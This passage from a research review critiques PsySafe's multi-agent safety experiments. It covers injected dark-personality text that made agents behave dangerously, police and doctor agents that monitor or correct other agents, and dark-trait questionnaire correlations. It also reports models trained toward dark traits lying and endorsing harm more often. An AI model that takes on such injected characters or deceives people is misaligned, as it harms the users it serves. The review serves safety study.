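Here $m$ is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, and $h$ is the agent's own bias toward the first opinion. In an invented example with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, the agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time if the group is evenly split, but 4% of the time if everyone else holds the second.

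A group like this can get stuck on an opinion its members wouldn't have reached from an even start. With Gemma 3 27B, the formula predicted that this could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs. De Marzo and colleagues say that small numbers of adversarial agents can permanently change a group's opinion, but their main example added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, which isn't a small number. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. These agents were also only stating opinions, which is very different from helping with a harmful task.

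Conformity in PsySafe could therefore have spread a refusal if one agent objected early, or kept both agents dangerous if the second went along with the first, which may be what happened with Vicuna. Early refusals don't always last. In a group simulation in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), English-language agents with safety instructions refused 37–75% of the time in turns five and six, but only 11% and then 2% of the time in turns 12 and 13. They still objected in principle but went along with the concrete decisions. Refusals were back up to 75% by turn 14, so the rate probably depended heavily on what the agents were asked to do in each turn.

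### The police agent

Zhang and colleagues also tested adding a "police" agent to AutoGen, with instructions to check the other agents' responses for safety and correct them. The table compares conversations with and without this agent, using the small set and combined injection.

| Tasks | Police agent | Joint danger by round (%) | Process danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | 50.0, 46.6, 45.0 | 100.0% |
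| | Yes | 41.6, 23.6, 15.0 | 100.0% |
| Dangerous | No | 38.4, 27.6, 21.5 | 98.4% |
| | Yes | 38.4, 10.7, 4.6 | 98.4% |

By the third round, the police agent had cut joint danger by two-thirds on harmless tasks and by nearly four-fifths on dangerous ones. This is stronger evidence than the transcripts provide that GPT-3.5 agents will change course when another agent criticizes them. The harmless-task comparison is slightly uncertain because the results without police changed between the preprint and the final version, while the results with police did not. But the preprint's third-round rate without police was 41.6%, so the effect is large in both versions.

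Process danger didn't change because the police agent could only respond to what the others had already written. It often kept them from continuing the dangerous behavior together, but it didn't prevent the first dangerous message. That may be enough if a person reviews the whole conversation before anyone acts on it, but the correction could come too late if another program acts on each message as it arrives.

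## Do agents' personality test scores predict dangerous behavior?

In PsySafe, agents with darker personality test scores behaved dangerously more often. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 and call it strong. But the inserted text raised both the scores and the rate of dangerous behavior, so the correlation may mostly reflect which agents had received the text. Scores predicted dangerous behavior poorly across the ten underlying models. Most later studies have also found only a weak link between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

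### The questionnaire

The test measures the "dark triad", three personality traits that all involve a tendency to pursue one's own benefit despite harm to others. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, associate Machiavellianism with strategic manipulation, narcissism with grandiosity and a sensitive ego, and psychopathy with a lack of normal feeling for other people.

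Zhang and colleagues adapted the "Dirty Dozen", a 12-item questionnaire that the psychologists Peter Jonason and Gregory Webster published in 2010. Four items are about manipulating people, four are about callousness and lack of remorse, and four are about wanting admiration, attention, status and favors. For each item, the agent chooses "not me" (1 point), "describes me somewhat" (5 points) or "definitely me" (9 points), and explains its choice. The total, or dark-trait score, ranges from 12 to 108. An agent that chose "describes me somewhat" four times and "not me" eight times would score 28.

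The table gives the average scores on the full set, with harmless tasks first and dangerous tasks second.

| System | No injection | User input | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 30.0, 29.6 | 41.1, 33.3 | 76.6, 68.0 |
| AutoGen | 33.0, 31.1 | 51.1, 32.1 | 81.9, 79.2 |
| MetaGPT | 33.6, 36.6 | 60.1, 61.0 | 79.9, 79.3 |
| AutoGPT | 29.3, 26.4 | 58.5, 57.4 | 88.1, 87.8 |

Average scores were between 26 and 37 without injection and between 68 and 88 under combined injection, so the inserted text clearly raises scores. The text describes a deceitful character who doesn't care about others, and several test items are about deceit and indifference, so an agent could score high just by repeating that description. The items are also worded as hypothetical, which may make it easier for an agent to answer in character.

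### What does a correlation of 0.41 mean?

Zhang and colleagues used the point-biserial correlation, which measures how closely a number (here, the dark-trait score) is related to a yes-or-no outcome (whether the judge called the behavior dangerous):

$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar{x}_D - \bar{x}_S}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar{x}_D$ and $\bar{x}_S$ are the average scores in the dangerous and safe cases, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $p$ is the share of cases that were dangerous. The first part of the formula is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The second part is largest, at 0.5, when half the cases are dangerous.

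The correlation of 0.41 between agents' test scores and dangerous behavior is moderate, though a yes-or-no outcome usually keeps this coefficient from reaching 1. Its square is 0.17, so the scores account for about 17% of the variation in whether behavior was dangerous. The reported p-value of 0.0 means only that a correlation this large would be very unlikely if scores and danger were unrelated. With thousands of outputs, even a weak correlation can have a tiny p-value.

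The January 2024 preprint and the final version both associate higher scores with more dangerous behavior, although one sentence in the preprint mistakenly associates them with safer behavior.

The bigger problem is that the calculation seems to pool all four systems, with and without injection. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 agents without injection all score 30 and five of them behave dangerously, while 100 agents with injection all score 80 and 40 of them behave dangerously. Then 45 of the 200 agents, or 22.5%, are dangerous. The average score is 74.4 in the dangerous cases and 49.4 in the safe ones, and the standard deviation is 25:

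$$r_{pb} = \frac{74.4 - 49.4}{25}\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775} \approx 0.42$$

This is almost exactly PsySafe's result, even though the score can't be used to tell dangerous agents from safe ones within either group. Anyone who knew which agents had received the text could predict their behavior just as well without the scores.

A fair test would calculate the correlation separately for agents that received the same text and the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues plot the scores of dangerous and safe cases separately for each system. The two groups are far apart in AutoGPT but overlap a lot in MetaGPT. These plots have the same problem, though, if each one still mixes injected and uninjected agents.

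### When did the scores miss?

With user-input injection, at least one AutoGen agent behaved dangerously in 76.9% of dangerous tasks, up from 31.2% without it. The average personality test score on these tasks was 32.1 with injection and 31.1 without, and a person relying on the test would have considered the agents normal.

With user-input injection on harmless tasks, MetaGPT's average personality test score was 60.1, higher than AutoGen's 51.1. But MetaGPT produced something dangerous in only 2.6% of tasks, compared with 99.5% for AutoGen.

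Averages can also hide differences between agents. AutoGPT's two steps averaged 58.5 under user-input injection on harmless tasks, with a standard deviation of 24.8. With only two scores, that means they were about 83 and 34, or 76 and 41 if the researchers used the sample formula. The lower score is fairly close to the uninjected average of 29.3. But both steps were dangerous in 60.2% of tasks, so the lower-scoring step was dangerous at least that often.

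Where the text was inserted also affected the agents' behavior in ways that the score didn't reflect. On the small set's harmless tasks, AutoGen's agents averaged 82.3 when the text was only in their standing instructions and 54.0 when it came only with the user's request. Yet both agents were dangerous in the first round more than twice as often when the text came only with the request (38.3% against 16.6%).

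### Did darker models behave more dangerously?

The ten-model comparison avoids part of the pooling problem because every model received combined injection, although Claude 2 also got an extra jailbreak prompt. The table shows correlations calculated from the models' average scores and danger rates. Zhang and colleagues give no score for Claude 2 on dangerous tasks, so the correlations for those tasks cover nine models.

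| Tasks | Models | Score and first-round joint danger | Score and process danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Dangerous | 9 | 0.13 | −0.09 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation would have to be at least 0.63 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and with nine, at least 0.67. The sample is too small to rule out a real relationship, especially with process danger on harmless tasks, but the results provide little support for one.

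The two versions of GPT-4 show that the score can be a very poor predictor of dangerous behavior. On harmless tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.3 and the earlier GPT-4 scored 98.6. GPT-4 Turbo's answers evidently described a terrible character, but its two agents were never both dangerous in the same round. The earlier GPT-4's agents were both dangerous in the first round in 61.6% of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that larger open models are riskier because they are better at taking on the dark traits. The cleanest test is to compare the three sizes of Llama 2, which belong to the same model family. On harmless tasks, first-round joint danger rose with size, from 5.0% for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) to 20.0% for the largest (70 billion). But on dangerous tasks, the largest model had the lowest rate, 6.2%.

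The scores don't explain this pattern well either. Between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the average score on harmless tasks rose from 70.0 to 103.3. Process danger rose from 35.0% to 63.3%, which fits the paper's explanation, but joint danger increased by only one task out of 60. Differences between model families were much larger. Vicuna also has 13 billion parameters, but its joint danger rate on harmless tasks was more than ten times that of the 13-billion Llama 2 model. Size may matter, but three models from one family aren't enough to establish a general trend.

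### The "doctor" defense

Zhang and colleagues used the questionnaire in a defense modeled on psychotherapy. Each agent takes the test before it acts. If the score is too high, a "doctor" agent receives the first agent's answers and standing instructions. The doctor rewrites the instructions to replace negative traits with positive ones, while keeping the description of the agent's job. The agent then retakes the test, and the process repeats until its score is low enough.

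In AutoGen, the doctor agent reduced process danger from 100% to 21.6% on harmless tasks and from 98.4% to 26.2% on dangerous ones. It can lower this rate because, unlike the police agent, it acts before the first message.

However, the rewriting also removes the inserted text from the agents' standing instructions. That alone could improve their behavior, whether or not they had anything like a mental state to treat. When the researchers left the personality description out of the attack, process danger was 3.3% on harmless tasks and 38.5% on dangerous ones. Leaving it out was therefore more effective than the doctor on harmless tasks but less effective on dangerous ones.

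The doctor may still have done more than delete the inserted text. It edits only the standing instructions, and AutoGen's process danger on harmless tasks was 100% even when the inserted text came only with the user's request. If the requests still carried that text while the doctor was in use, the new positive descriptions must have counteracted it. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the doctor's rewriting with simply deleting the text from the standing instructions.

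The process was supposed to stop at a score of 20, but the reported score with the doctor is 44.2, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. A score of 20 allows only two "somewhat" answers or one "definitely". Uninjected agents averaged at least 26, so many ordinary agents would have needed treatment too. Perhaps the agents passed the test and the user's request then raised their scores again, or the doctor stopped after a certain number of attempts.

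### Do models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior?

Studies that compare models without giving them a harmful character have mostly found only a weak match between test scores and behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about broad traits such as agreeableness and self-control, then tested them on tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on humans would predict, which is about what chance would give.

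Broad human traits might be the wrong thing to ask a language model about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. The models' answers were consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was 0.09. For caution, which includes refusing ambiguous requests and is the closest of these traits to safety, the correlation was −0.14. Noisy ratings don't explain the mismatch, because the human raters detected real differences in caution.

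Contreras also found that on one trait, helpful engagement with the user, self-descriptions matched AI judges' ratings (0.53) much better than human ratings (0.18). PsySafe's correlation presumably relies on an AI judge too. Its human check produced similar overall danger rates, but PsySafe didn't test whether the questionnaire scores correlated as strongly with the human's verdicts.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models' descriptions of how they give advice with the advice they gave. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But in dilemmas on which people were divided, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

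Models sometimes describe themselves less favorably than their behavior warrants. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models often described themselves as more prone to emotional impulsiveness than they were in concrete scenarios. Across all the traits in that study, questionnaire answers differed from behavior by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average behavior of several models predicted a particular model's behavior far better than its self-reports did, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.04 across a range of tests.

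### Why do some studies find a stronger link?

Lulla and colleagues provide the best evidence that models with higher dark-trait scores can also make more harmful choices. They trained versions of seven models to give the most extreme answers to dark-trait questionnaires, using at most about 140 items. The models then scored higher on a different questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. Models trained on all three traits endorsed harmful actions in 44.3% of dilemmas where the harm had no good justification, up from 22.3% for the original models. Given three opportunities to gain by deceiving someone, they lied an average of 1.44 times, up from 1.03.

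This evidence is stronger than PsySafe's in one respect, because the training changed the models themselves rather than just giving them a character description to follow. But the training still caused both the high scores and the harmful choices. The experiment shows that training models strongly toward dark traits can change both, even if small, natural differences in self-description predict very little.

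The studies also disagree because they differ in whether the model can still see the relevant text when it acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at an average of 0.40 across three of the four tasks. Answers to questions about broad traits predicted almost nothing about behavior, even in the same conversation.

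When the test and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result to priming, meaning that the earlier questions had influenced the behavior they were supposed to predict. There is even more reason to expect PsySafe's agents to behave consistently with their test scores, because the inserted text both described their character and told them to act on it.

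Giving a model a character doesn't always change what it does. Han and colleagues found that telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. PsySafe used much more forceful prompts, and its tasks gave the agents a more obvious way to act in character than a card game or a question about a moral dilemma would. For example, almost any plan for a website can include a deceptive feature.

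Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found both patterns in a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt describing a Machiavellian character raised its dark-trait questionnaire score from 2.56 to 4.66 on a five-point scale. Its answers about what it would do in everyday situations also became darker, rising from 1.38 to 4.83. The researchers also amplified features, patterns of activity inside the model associated with particular concepts. Amplifying features found by searching for words such as "narcissistic" raised the questionnaire score but left the answers about everyday situations unchanged. Amplifying features that distinguished dark from kind responses raised both scores.

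Even the Machiavellian prompt didn't make the model lie more in a separate task where it could gain by misleading someone. Its near-maximum score therefore didn't predict deception, one of the behaviors most closely associated with a Machiavellian character. A better way to predict danger in a system like PsySafe's would probably be to ask agents about specific harmful acts in a separate conversation, then compare their answers with what agents given the same instructions do.
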